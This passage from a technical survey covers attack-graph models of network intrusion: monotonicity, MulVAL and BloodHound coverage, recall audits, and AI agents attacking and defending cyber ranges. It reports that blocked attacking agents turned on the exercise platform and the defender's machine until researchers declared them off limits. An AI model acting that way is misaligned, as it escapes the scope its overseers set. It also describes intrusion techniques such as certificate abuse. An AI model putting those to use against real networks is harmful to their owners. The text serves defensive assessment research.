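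The ban on negation still allows a modeller to include some attacks that require a machine to be down. The session takeover that Phillips and Swiler describe works only after the attacker has disabled the legitimate user's machine. A modeller can include it by treating "the user's machine is disabled" as something the attacker gains. But the model then keeps the machine disabled for the rest of the analysis, even if in reality its owner restarts it a minute later.

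### What the assumption buys

Under monotonicity, the analysis stores one true-or-false value per condition, and that value changes at most once. Ammann and colleagues use this in a layered algorithm that computes the same set as the procedure for the invented payroll network and also records which steps produce each condition. In each layer, the algorithm finds the steps whose preconditions were all in the set at the end of the previous layer. It marks each of their postconditions with the step's name and the layer number, unless that step has already marked the condition. It stops when a layer produces no new marks.

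The marks let an analyst work backward from the goal. For each condition the attacker needs, the analyst picks one step that produces it, then does the same for that step's preconditions, until only initial conditions remain. The result is a minimal attack, in which no step can be dropped without making another step impossible. A variant of the search collects every step that belongs to at least one minimal attack.

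With |A| conditions and |E| concrete steps, the marking takes O(|A|²·|E|) operations. Because the set only grows, there are at most |A| layers, and each needs at most |A|·|E| operations to compare the steps with the conditions. If no step involves more than two hosts, both |A| and |E| grow roughly with the square of the number of hosts. Doubling the number of hosts can then multiply the worst-case number of operations by 64, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

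The alternative at the time was model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated requirement. A state specifies whether each condition is true or false. Ammann and colleagues compare their method with a run from *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002) on a network with 5 hosts and 8 kinds of attack step. The run took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Each state took 229 bits to describe, so about 10^69 states were conceivable. Their monotonic method would need at most 229 nodes for the same problem, one for each bit.

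Each node in the model checker's graph is a state of the whole network and shows which conditions hold at the same time, while each node in the smaller graph is a single condition. If conditions are never lost once gained, an attacker who can reach two of them separately can also hold both together, so the smaller graph omits nothing that affects the verdict. If conditions can be lost, being able to reach each one doesn't guarantee that the attacker can hold both at once.

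### The chain that the detector misses

The three-host example from *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* shows what the simplification can hide. The attacker's machine is outside a firewall, and the other two hosts are behind it. An intrusion detector watches traffic that crosses the firewall, but not traffic between the two inner hosts. The attacker wants administrator rights on the second inner host.

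The example's 60 conditions comprise 18 for vulnerabilities, 27 for connectivity, 6 for trust between hosts and 9 for privileges. (The paper once gives 54, the total without the trust relationships.) The eight relevant steps, out of 30, form three minimal chains:

| Chain | Steps | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Through the login service | take over the first host through its login service; from there, make the second host trust it; log in to the second host; gain administrator rights through a local flaw | misses it |
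| Direct | from outside, make the second host trust the attacker's machine; log in from outside; gain administrator rights through the local flaw | sees it |
| Through planted trust | from outside, make the first host trust the attacker's machine; log in from outside; then continue to the second host as in the chain through the login service | sees it |

The example is adapted from *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002), where it is not monotonic. In that version, the takeover through the login service has the precondition that the attacker lacks administrator rights on the target, and one of its effects is to stop the login service. Ammann and colleagues drop the precondition, which does no harm because repeating the takeover would gain the attacker nothing. They also drop the effect, because an attacker with administrator rights can usually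 restart the service.

The only chain the detector misses therefore begins with a step that shuts down the login service it exploits on the first host. In the original model the chain still works, because no later step needs that service. But the attacker has to keep control of the first host for the next two steps. If the connection drops before the attacker has restarted the service, the attacker can't repeat the takeover, and both remaining chains set off the alarm. The monotonic graph would still correctly show that the attacker can gain administrator rights on the second host, but it would wrongly show that this can be done undetected.

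### The defence of monotonicity

Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks are not strictly monotonic, but argue that most can be modelled as if they were. In port forwarding, for example, the attacker uses an intermediate host to relay traffic to a third host that trusts it. The relay occupies a port (a numbered connection point) on the intermediate host, so a second relay cannot use that port, but a clever attacker can often manage with one port by switching between the relays. The "code green" exploit installs a patch that closes the flaw it used, which keeps other attackers out but does not hinder the one already inside.

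They also report that their laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers without finding one for which monotonicity was less plausible than in these examples. They add that this is "hardly a guarantee".

As the examples suggest, the monotonic verdict is exactly right if, after every step, the attacker can restore whatever that step destroyed without giving up anything else. The attacker can then take the steps in the order of the layers, repair the damage after each step, and always hold everything the algorithm has marked so far.

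Port forwarding meets this condition only in part. Switching between relays is enough if the attacker needs them at different times, but not if a later step needs both at once. The other two examples depend on the attacker keeping control of the host. Restarting the login service takes administrator rights on the machine where it runs, and an attacker who loses a host patched by "code green" cannot return through the same flaw. The defence therefore works for services and ports but assumes continued control of the host, the asset that matters most. Getting caught is an obvious way to lose that control, and Ammann and colleagues leave it out of their model. Their year of experience encoding exploits one at a time shows what each exploit does to a host, but not how often an intruder loses control during a long operation.

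### Why planning is easier without losses

Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, reaches a similar view from research on automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Hoffmann numbers the simplifying assumptions in attack-planning models. The first five describe the model behind a commercial tool from Core Security, and the other three apply to models in which the attacker is uncertain whether an exploit will work.

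| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Known network graph | the attacker knows which hosts are connected |
| 2. Known host configurations | the attacker knows what each host runs |
| 3. Static network | attacks change neither connections nor configurations |
| 4. Monotonic actions | the attacker never loses an asset once gained |
| 5. Actions are hops | each action leads from a controlled host to a new one |
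| 6. Succeed or nothing | a failed exploit has no effect |
| 7. Outcome fixed by configuration | the same exploit on the same configuration always has the same result |
| 8. Apply once | the attacker tries each exploit at most once on each target |

Assumption 4 in the list excludes losses in general, but an analyst who checks it by going through each step's listed effects will consider only what happens when the step succeeds. Assumption 6 concerns steps that fail, and Hoffmann notes that some exploits can crash the target. For an agent that tries many exploits before one works, the damage from failures may matter more.

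Hoffmann considers monotonicity reasonable because attackers typically keep the assets they gain, such as access rights and passwords, unless detection ends the attack. The paper leaves defenders out, partly to keep the models simple and partly because the attack is basically over once a defender notices it.

Planners describe an action by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. They call the version of a problem that ignores all deletions its delete relaxation, and Hoffmann points out that the 2002 algorithm reinvented a standard technique for solving it. Without deletions, an attacker never benefits from taking the same step twice, so no plan needs more steps than there are different actions. Each step only has to come after those that supply its preconditions. With deletions, a step taken too early can remove a fact that a later step needs, so the planner has to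 track which facts are true at the same time. The 60 conditions in the three-host example have more than 10^18 combinations, although an attacker can reach only a small fraction of them.

Even when an analysis assumes that attackers never lose privileges, finding the attack with the fewest steps is computationally hard. Finding a minimal attack, meaning one that fails if any step is removed, takes much less computation and is usually enough for an assessor who wants to know whether an agent can reach a target.

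### Models in which access can be lost

The model checker that Jha and colleagues use accepts steps that make conditions false, as well as events that the attacker does not cause, such as link failures, user errors and recovery actions by administrators. Jha and colleagues prove that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model and nothing irrelevant to those attacks. The drawback is that the model checker has to handle a large number of states.

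Their model also records whether an alarm has gone off, but in their example this variable only labels the attack as detected. The intruder carries on and can still reach the goal. To represent eviction, an assessor has to add a response, such as administrators closing the intruder's sessions after an alarm.

General planning languages also allow actions to delete facts. Hoffmann places a 2005 model by Boddy and colleagues in this category. That model covers insider attacks and physical actions such as looking over someone's shoulder. In a later model by Hoffmann and co-workers, exploits can crash their targets. This model also represents what the attacker does not know, but the computation was feasible for only one host at a time.

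As a compromise, a rule-based analysis can represent attacks as rules that may delete facts. Fast algorithms handle sets of rules that do not interfere with one another, and shortcuts keep most practical cases manageable when rules do interfere. This approach suits networks in which most steps do not harm the attacker and only a few destroy something important.

None of these methods discovers side effects by itself. If nobody has recorded that an exploit crashes a server, the model treats the crash as impossible. The closed-world assumption therefore applies to lost privileges as well as to attack steps, so a model that allows privileges to be lost can still overstate what an agent can do.

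### Agents against active defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put attacking and defending agents on the same network. The attacker always used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the GPT-6 models tested on Zero Energy. The attacker received an entry point and objectives but no map of the internal network. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organization's own hardware. The defender had administrator passwords and could add firewall rules, stop processes, change passwords and isolate hosts.

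The first set of contests took place in 60-minute sessions on MHBench, an open-source collection of test networks. The attacker had to collect flags, which are tokens placed on the target machines.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one host | Defender on every host | One central defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the host | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

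The zeros are impressive, but they provide little evidence about losing privileges. The defenders closed the machines' firewalls before the attacker had established itself, so it had almost no privileges to lose. A monotonic graph built from the new firewall settings could have predicted this result. The error would come from using a graph of the network from before the defenders changed it.

The second set used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies training networks to governments and armed forces. One modelled a corporate network, and the other modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency. Defenders had a 30-minute head start, and the researchers counted the hosts on which the attacker gained the highest level of control.

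| Exercise | Defender | Duration | Hosts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | none, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | none, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organizations | none, several sessions | about 48 h in total | 16 (one or more outside the planned 15) |
| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
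| Two organizations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In the company exercise, the Opus defender changed all the passwords in the Windows domain, the centrally administered group of machines and accounts. It noticed the attacker after about two hours and blocked its address. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and that system's logs had recorded the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read a new administrator password and took over the domain.

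The monotonic verdict "reachable" was therefore right, although the intrusion took almost three times as long as the faster undefended session. Changing the passwords invalidated the old ones, but the attacker obtained a valid one. This case also counts against Hoffmann's view that detection practically ends the contest, but the exercise with two organizations supports it. There the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker gained nothing in six more hours of attempts.

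These figures are too few to show how much difference a defender makes. Each pairing of attacker and defender had only one run in each exercise, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the exercises. In the company exercise, the first undefended session also ended with six hosts, after workstations crashed, so the defender may not have caused the drop from 11 to 6. In the other exercise, the total of 16 took about 48 hours, while the first undefended session compromised only three hosts in a little over four hours. With alias2-mini as the defender, existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts provided most of the protection.

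Eviction can also change which steps an agent tries. When defenders blocked the attacking agents during development of the tests, the agents targeted the platform hosting the exercise and the defender's machine, until the researchers declared both out of bounds. An assessor who adds lost privileges to an attack graph without adding such alternatives may understate what the agent can reach.

### Losses that need no defender

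An agent's own actions can also reduce its chances of success. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned ports and guessed passwords so noisily that the defenders detected it easily. In the company exercise, the Opus defender counted 6,192 attempts to guess a login. In a typical attack graph, a failed guess leaves the network unchanged, but many failed guesses can lead a defender to block the agent. The researchers expect that a quieter attacker would be harder to detect, so the results may exaggerate how often agents hurt their own chances this way.

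Crashes remove access more directly. In the first undefended company session, the workstation crashes prevented the agent from completing the compromise. Whatever caused the crashes, the agent lost the use of machines that a monotonic graph would have treated as still available.

The clearest self-inflicted losses of access happened to defenders. One closed a web server's firewall before adding an exception for itself and could no longer reach the server. Another, using alias2-mini, disabled password logins on its own machine before installing a login key and was locked out for the rest of the exercise. Both would have kept their access if they had done the same two steps in the opposite order, but a monotonic graph treats the two orders as equivalent. Attackers could make the same mistake, since they also change settings on the machines they control.

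Access gained with a session token or one-time code may expire after a fixed time, even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. An assessor can treat such access as permanent only if the agent keeps a way to renew it, such as the underlying password. The agent's speed also matters, because a token that lasts an hour may be enough for an agent that finishes in 20 minutes but not for one that needs an afternoon.

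An agent may also lose its record of access that still works. In sessions longer than eight hours, the record of the attack approached the limit of what the model could process at once. The agent's software then summarized the older parts, and the summaries left out credentials and scan results. The agent rescanned hosts and repeated attacks it had already completed. Saving important findings in files reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

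When an agent forgets a password, the network does not change. The password still opens the server, so another agent that has it could continue. If an assessor removes the password from the graph, the verdict therefore applies only to this agent and its current software. Forgetting sets an agent back more when a step cannot be repeated. The agent can reread the file containing the password if it still has access, but not if its first visit crashed the only service through which it could reach the file.

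Faults in the test setup can also look like losses. On a training network with 15 machines, eight of ten runs by the older Claude Opus 4.5 captured at most one of 27 flags because connections failed or tools stopped responding. An assessor who counted these runs as failed intrusions would be measuring the test setup more than the agent.

### Choosing a model

The monotonic algorithm is a good place to start because it takes little compute, and a result of "not reachable" still holds if privileges can be lost. If the result is "reachable", the assessor can concentrate on the steps that belong to at least one minimal attack. In the three-host example, that means checking eight steps instead of 30.

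For each of these steps, the assessor lists what the step can destroy, both when it succeeds and when it fails. The list should include any alarms the step raises and how much of an expiring credential's remaining lifetime it uses up. The assessor then checks whether the agent can regain each item with what it still has, whether it must give up something else to do so, and how much time, how much noise and how many further attempts this would take. The assessor has to consider every step in the graph, because the agent may recover by using a step that belongs to no minimal attack.

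The answers determine which model is adequate:

- If the agent can cheaply regain everything without giving up anything else, the monotonic graph is enough.
- If regaining something is possible but expensive, the graph can still show whether the agent can reach the target. A prediction of how long this takes or how likely it is needs the extra cost.
- If a loss is permanent or forces the agent to give up something it needs, the model must be able to delete facts. When only a few steps cause such losses, the assessor can check the possible orders by hand.
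- If the outcome depends on expiry times or on how defenders respond, the model needs a clock and a description of the response. Where nobody can describe the response well, a test against active defenders is more informative.

The choice can matter a great deal, as in this invented case. An agent wants to open a research archive. Opening it takes 20 minutes, and the agent needs both an administrator session on a control server and a valid unlock code the whole time. The agent starts with an ordinary account that can contact the control server and a help-desk server, and it works on one step at a time.

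| Step | Time | Gain | Loss | Can the agent regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the control server | 25 min | administrator session | the service used for the takeover crashes | only after the service restarts at midnight |
| Steal an unlock code from the help desk | 5 min | code valid for 40 min | an alarm goes off, and 10 min after the theft administrators close all sessions on the control server | only by taking over the control server again |
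| Open the archive | 20 min | the archive's contents | nothing | not applicable |

The monotonic algorithm wrongly reports the archive as reachable, because it marks the session and the code in its first layer and the archive in its second. The agent can't open the archive in either order. If it takes over the control server first, administrators close its session 10 minutes after it steals the code, when the archive is only half open. If it steals the code first, the takeover uses up 25 of the code's 40 minutes and leaves 15, too few to open the archive. Stealing a second code would set off another alarm, and the agent would lose its new session. If it waits until midnight, it faces the same two choices again.

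A model that deletes facts but has no clock also gives the wrong answer. It correctly rules out taking over the control server first, but it allows the opposite order because the code never expires in the model. Only the model that tracks time gives the correct answer, "not reachable".

That result applies only to this agent. An agent that needs 15 minutes for the takeover can steal the code first, gain its session after the administrators have closed the old ones, and open the archive with five minutes to spare. If the takeover takes only eight minutes, the agent has to delay it, or the administrators will close the new session too. Two copies of the original slow agent could also succeed by working in parallel, if one starts the takeover 10 minutes before the other obtains the code.

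## Auditing the graph for known attack steps it lacks

An attack graph can lack a step even when someone has published the flaw or technique behind it. The omission may be a missing fact or a missing rule. An assessor can measure such omissions by collecting attacks that have succeeded and checking whether the graph contains them.

### From disclosure to edge

Five stages have to work for a published flaw to become a correct edge in the graph. An old Windows flaw, CVE-2008-4250, illustrates them. Its identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with a November 2012 attack exercise in which attackers used this flaw to take over 24 machines.

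| Stage | What has to happen | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | analysts record which products the flaw affects and what it lets an attacker do | the entry has a number and little else | empty fields in the entry |
| Detection | a scanner finds the flaw on a host | the scanner has no check for it, or the check fails | a second scanner or a manual inspection finds the flaw |
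| Translation | a script turns the scan result into facts | the script drops or misreads a field | the scan report and the fact base disagree |
| Rule | a rule uses those facts | no rule covers this effect | the fact takes part in no derivation |
| Preconditions and postconditions | the rule requires and grants the right things | it requires too much or grants too little | the edge exists, but real attackers get further than it predicts |

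The scanner did not report CVE-2008-4250, although the database entry correctly described its impact as severe. When Sommestad and Sandström added the vulnerability by hand, a rule applied to it but had the wrong postcondition. The rule gave the attacker an ordinary user's rights on the machine, while the real attack gave full control, so a better scanner alone would not have produced a correct edge.

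### The vulnerability database in 2026

The usual source for the first stage is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its analysts "enrich" CVE entries with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced that, from 15 April 2026, it would no longer try to enrich every entry. It still lists all flaws but enriches only those that meet its priority criteria, such as being in a government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

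NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* reports that the backlog rose from 13,000 entries in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST's management had neither resolved the backlog nor kept pace with new submissions. NIST has since moved all backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, treats this category as the one to monitor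 and sets aside the other status counts on the NVD's dashboard.

Enriched entries can also become outdated, because NIST now re-analyses a changed entry only if it knows the change materially affects the enrichment. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organization has supplied one.

Not all of these gaps affect the attack graph. The scanner vendor Tenable states that it does not rely on the NVD to develop its checks, so its scanner may detect a flaw that NIST never enriched. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and detection is only the second stage. MulVAL also requires data on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely and what kind of loss it causes. If neither the scanner nor the NVD entry supplies these details, the flaw appears in the scan report but triggers no rule.

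The backlog never included flaws that attackers already exploit, so it matters less to an assessor concerned with ordinary human intruders. It matters more to an assessor of AI agents, because an agent that can turn a published flaw into a working attack doesn't have to wait until others have exploited it. NIST also warns that its criteria may miss flaws with a high impact. A national backlog figure doesn't show how many backlogged flaws affect a particular network. To find out, the assessor can list the products on that network, look up their CVE entries, and count how many lack a field that the rule base needs.

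### What scanners miss

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, tested seven scanners on a network of 28 hosts that security researchers and professionals had set up. They scanned the hosts with and without login credentials. They judged scanning with credentials usable, but automated scanning could not accurately identify every flaw. It was also more accurate on Windows than on Linux. Sommestad and Sandström summarize the result by saying that scanners find only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network.

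That figure should not serve as an estimate for a current product, because vendors have rewritten their scanners and added checks for many thousands of flaws since 2011. Newer comparisons also have limits. *Network vulnerability scanners benchmark 2024* (2024) reports scans run in January 2024, mostly with default settings, and scores both detection availability and detection accuracy. A scanner vendor published the benchmark and has an interest in the result. A student thesis, *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, compared scan reports with the software and flaws actually present on virtual machines. It found that neither of its two scanners, Nexpose and OpenVAS, was accurate and consistent.

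Inconsistency matters because an attack graph is usually built from one scan. If a second scan of an unchanged host reports different flaws, the graph's edges change too, and a target may go from "not reachable" to "reachable" even though the network is the same. The thesis also combined the two scanners' reports. Accepting every flaw that either scanner reports misses fewer real flaws but admits more false ones, and accepting only the flaws that both report has the opposite effect. The first choice is safer for a "not reachable" verdict, because extra edges cannot hide a route.

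### MulVAL against two teams of attackers

Sommestad and Sandström's study used an exercise with 199 target machines in eight fictitious organizations. Scripts imitated office workers who clicked every link and opened every attachment. Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish Armed Forces, had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden on the machines. Both teams used only public tools and publicly known exploits, so a graph built from public knowledge could in principle have included nearly everything they did. MulVAL's input was the network's configuration and the results of repeated Nexpose scans.

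The teams gained full control of 40 machines. MulVAL had predicted six of them.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Compromised | Not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise and only 8% of those it had marked as possible. Each of the 34 successful attacks on machines in the first group shows that MulVAL was wrong about that machine. The 8% figure is weaker evidence of error, because a machine that survived two days may still be vulnerable, and the teams sometimes scanned a host without finding an attack they considered worth trying.

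On all 34 machines, the attackers had used a flaw that Nexpose did not report. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws, MulVAL predicted the compromise of only seven more machines, which raised its recall (the share of successful attacks that the graph derives) from 15% to 33%. It still missed the other 27 because it gave an attacker only ordinary user rights after any remote exploit. After they also corrected this postcondition, MulVAL predicted all 40 compromises according to the paper's results section, or all but one according to its conclusion.

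The correct predictions were less accurate than they look. Even after the missing flaws had been added, none of the 13 predicted attacks matched what the attackers had done. MulVAL's paths to full control required an additional local exploit or an administrator account taken elsewhere, while the attackers had gained full control in one step. Sommestad and Sandström also tried counting a machine as predicted if MulVAL derived any access to it at all. This raised recall to 100%, but it also marked the vast majority of the untouched machines as open to attack, so the predictions did little to distinguish them from the compromised ones.

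The study tested one scanner with one attack-graph tool, and nobody had updated some of the machines in a decade. Its percentages therefore do not transfer to a network in 2026, but auditors can still use its procedure of repairing one stage and running the tool again.

### Which attacks have rules

Researchers have extended MulVAL's rule base many times since 2005. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) gathers these extensions and matches every rule to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders behave. Modellers can use the comparison to find techniques that have no rule at all, and rules that their copy of MulVAL lacks but that may have been available in someone else's extension for years.

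Such a mapping gives an optimistic estimate of coverage. Attackers can carry out an ATT&CK technique in several ways, and a rule may represent only one of them. The rule's preconditions may also be wrong, or the scanner may not collect the facts the rule needs. Matching rules to techniques tests only the fourth of the five stages.

### A path that appeared in an unchanged network

Certificate abuse in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and machines, is a well-documented case of a missing rule. Active Directory Certificate Services issues digital certificates, some of which can replace a password at login. On 17 June 2021, Schroeder and Christensen described several ways to abuse the service in *Certified Pre-Owned*. In the simplest, ESC1, an ordinary user can request a certificate in another person's name and log in as that person, even as an administrator.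 Nearly every environment they had examined for such misconfigurations was vulnerable.

BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps that draws attack graphs of Active Directory, had been in use since 2016. It gained support for certificate abuse more than two and a half years after the publication, on 24 January 2024, when SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 1* (2024) announced an early-access edge for ESC1. Some users could see such routes earlier because Oliver Lyak, an independent researcher, had made a modified version of BloodHound that covered certificate services.

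Suppose a company misconfigured its certificate service in 2021, creating the only route from an ordinary account to full control of its domain. In December 2023, the standard version of BloodHound would have shown no route. In February 2024, with the new feature switched on and fresh data, it would have shown one, although nobody had changed the network. If an AI agent had taken that route in a 2023 test, an assessor relying on the graph might have credited it with a new discovery, even though the technique had been public for two years.

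The delay had to do with the step's complexity. ESC1 has nine preconditions, which concern who may request a certificate, what the certificate allows, whether anyone has to approve the request, and whether the domain trusts the issuer. BloodHound records such relations separately and combines them into an attack step, shown as an edge in the graph, only when all of them hold. A user can open the edge and inspect the facts behind it, which makes a wrong precondition easier to find.

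The new rule also needed new facts, because SharpHound, the program that collects data for BloodHound, had not previously read the part of the directory that stores certificate settings. Loading old data into the new version would therefore still have produced no path. One of the preconditions can also be recorded incorrectly. The permission to request certificates is stored in both the directory and the issuing server's own settings, but only the server's copy takes effect. SharpHound tries to read both and uses the server's copy when it can. If it can read only the directory, the graph may include a permission that is not in effect or omit one that is.

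In June 2021, Schroeder and Christensen wrote that they knew they had missed things, and within five days they issued a second version of their paper with corrected details for two of the abuses. A modeller who had written rules from the first version would have had to revise them. SpecterOps added further edges in stages. Its *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 2* (May 2024) covers ESC3 and forged "golden" certificates, and *Part 3* (September 2024) covers ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10. By August 2025, SpecterOps had counted eight new escalation techniques since the original paper (*Certify 2.0*, 2025). In late July 2026, it was still adding a variant of another technique, ESC14, which again required a newer version of SharpHound (SpecterOps, 2026).

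A "not reachable" verdict from BloodHound therefore needs a date and the version numbers of both the tool and the collector. So does a "reachable" verdict, because rules can also allow steps that an attacker couldn't take. *BloodHound v8* (Kohler, 2025) explains that the tool used to have a single type of edge for trust between domains, which made trust relationships look like routes even where no attacker could exploit them. Version 8 replaced it with four types that have narrower preconditions. In some networks this will have removed paths that the previous version displayed.

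### What OpenGraph changes

Version 8, released on 29 July 2025, also introduced OpenGraph, which lets users add their own kinds of nodes and edges to BloodHound. Before that, BloodHound's fixed data format forced researchers to build separate tools for other platforms. Kohler gives the example of KubeHound, which covers Kubernetes, a system for running applications. Separate tools also miss routes that cross between platforms, such as from a cloud account into Kubernetes. With OpenGraph, a user can connect an Active Directory account to a code repository, a password vault or a database server in one graph.

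Kohler says that work that used to take SpecterOps' researchers weeks or months now takes hours. This is the company's own figure, but even a much smaller reduction would matter in a case like ESC1. At launch, users could only explore the added data. In April 2026, SpecterOps added it to the commercial edition's analysis and findings (SpecterOps, 2026), and SpecterOps' *BloodHound 9.0* (2026) introduced a standard way to collect data from platforms such as GitHub and Okta.

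OpenGraph shortens the time between learning of a technique and having an edge for it, but it doesn't alert anyone that a technique is missing. Kohler says users can map anything, provided they can describe it as nodes and edges, so somebody still has to know the step and its preconditions. Users also take on more responsibility. Two assessors with the same version of BloodHound may now have different rule bases, so each has to document the extensions behind a verdict.

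### Measuring recall on known attacks

An audit tests all five stages together. It starts with a list of attack steps that have succeeded on the network being assessed or on an exact copy of it. These steps can come from past penetration tests, incident reports and runs on a cyber range. For each step, the list should record what the attacker held beforehand and what they gained. The modeller must not have used the list to build the graph, or the audit will only confirm that the graph contains the steps the modeller put into it.

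The assessor then draws a random sample of steps. For each one, the assessor gives the engine the conditions the attacker held and checks whether the graph derives the result through an edge for that step. Starting from the attacker's actual position prevents one missing step early in an intrusion from making all later steps look missing. Checking the edge as well as the result avoids counting accidental successes like those Sommestad and Sandström found.

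In an invented example, a test team has recorded 400 successful steps, and the assessor samples 50. The graph derives 38 of them, a recall of 76%. The sample could have been lucky or unlucky, so the result needs an interval. If p is the observed recall, n the sample size and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.76 and n = 50, it runs from 63% to 86%.

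To find out why the graph lacks the other 12 steps, the assessor goes through the stages in order, fixes the first fault and runs the engine again.

| First fault | Missed steps | Recovered by repairing that fault |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | 1 | 1 |
| Detection | 5 | 3 |
| Translation | 2 | 2 |
| Rule | 3 | 2 |
| Preconditions or postconditions | 1 | 1 |

Three steps remain missing after the first repair, two from the detection row and one from the rule row. If the postcondition is also wrong in each of them, errors in postconditions and preconditions affect four of the 12 misses, rather than the one shown in the middle column. Better scanning alone would raise recall in the sample to only 82%, because it would recover three of the five steps missed through detection failures.

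The formula assumes that the sampled steps are independent. For the six correct predictions out of 40 in the Swedish exercise, it gives an interval of 7% to 29%, but attackers compromised 24 of the 40 machines through the same flaw, so the sample contains far fewer than 40 independent observations. An assessor can reduce this problem by sampling flaws and techniques first and then taking one step for each. The interval also doesn't account for bias in the list the steps are drawn from. Penetration testers record the steps they are good at finding, and in the university test by Lin and colleagues, the findings of ten professionals overlapped little.

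Recall is higher for single steps than for whole routes. If the graph contains each step with probability 0.76, independently of the others, the probability that it contains all four steps of a route is only about one third. The graph may still contain another route to the target, but an assessor who uses it as an answer key will often find that it lacks at least one step of a correct route.

Even if the graph derived all 50 sampled steps, the interval would still extend down to 93%, so the graph could lack 28 of the 400 recorded steps. One of those could be enough to overturn a "not reachable" verdict. An assessor can therefore use recall to compare two graphs, or to decide whether rules written by a language model are an improvement, but not to certify a particular verdict.

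### Why the result does not extend to zero-day vulnerabilities

The audit samples only recorded attacks, so even a larger sample can't include a zero-day vulnerability that nobody has found yet. In the invented network, a recall of 76% means the graph contains about 304 of the 400 recorded steps. If the network also allows 100 steps through zero-day vulnerabilities, all absent from the graph, the graph contains 61% of the steps that work. With 400 such steps, the share falls to 38%, but the audit's result is 76% in both cases.

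Some repairs also apply to flaws discovered later. A corrected postcondition for remote exploits will be right for a future flaw with the same effect, once somebody adds that flaw to the fact base. A new scanner check for one published flaw doesn't help with later ones. An assessor who wants to know how well the graph will handle new discoveries should therefore look at the rule and postcondition rows of the table before the overall percentage.

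A stricter audit freezes the fact base and rule base at a past date and samples only attacks that became public afterwards. A BloodHound graph frozen at the start of June 2021 would have missed every certificate abuse that Schroeder and Christensen published that month. This comes closer to measuring how a graph handles unknown attacks, but the sample still leaves out flaws that their finders kept secret and any that an AI agent will be the first to find.

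## Adding hypothetical vulnerabilities and counting how many an attack needs

An analyst can allow for unreported flaws by assuming that every service an intruder can contact has one, and adding the corresponding edges to the graph. Nearly everything in most networks then becomes reachable, so it is of little use to ask only whether an intruder can reach an asset. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2014) instead counts how many different zero-day vulnerabilities an intruder needs to reach a given asset, without trying to estimate which flaws exist. The premise is that an intruder is less likely to have several unknown flaws that are usable on the same network at the same time than to have one.

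### The hypothetical edges

The model describes a network by its hosts, their services, the privileges available on each host, and the connections between hosts. Hosts include firewalls and other network devices, because these can have flaws too. Connections include those that a firewall currently blocks, since an intruder who takes over the firewall could open them. The model leaves out programs that an intruder can attack only from inside a host. Most hosts run many such programs, and an intruder who is inside can install more.

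Wang and colleagues add two kinds of edge:

- An attack on a service from another host. Its preconditions are that the service exists on the target, that a connection leads from the source host to the target, and that the intruder has a privilege on the source host. Its postcondition is the privilege under which the service runs.
- A privilege escalation within one host. Its preconditions are the privileges of the host's remote services, and its postcondition is a further privilege on the same host, such as full administrative control (called root on Unix systems).

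These conditions are the same for every unknown flaw. In the first version of the paper, from 2010, Wang and colleagues call them a worst case, because a real flaw may require more and give the intruder less. They also state there that an attack on a firewall reopens the connections it was blocking.

Edges for known flaws stay in the graph but don't add to the count. An analyst can also include recorded trust relationships and misconfigurations as uncounted edges. To allow for a dishonest employee or a user's mistake, the analyst adds the resulting privilege to the intruder's starting conditions.

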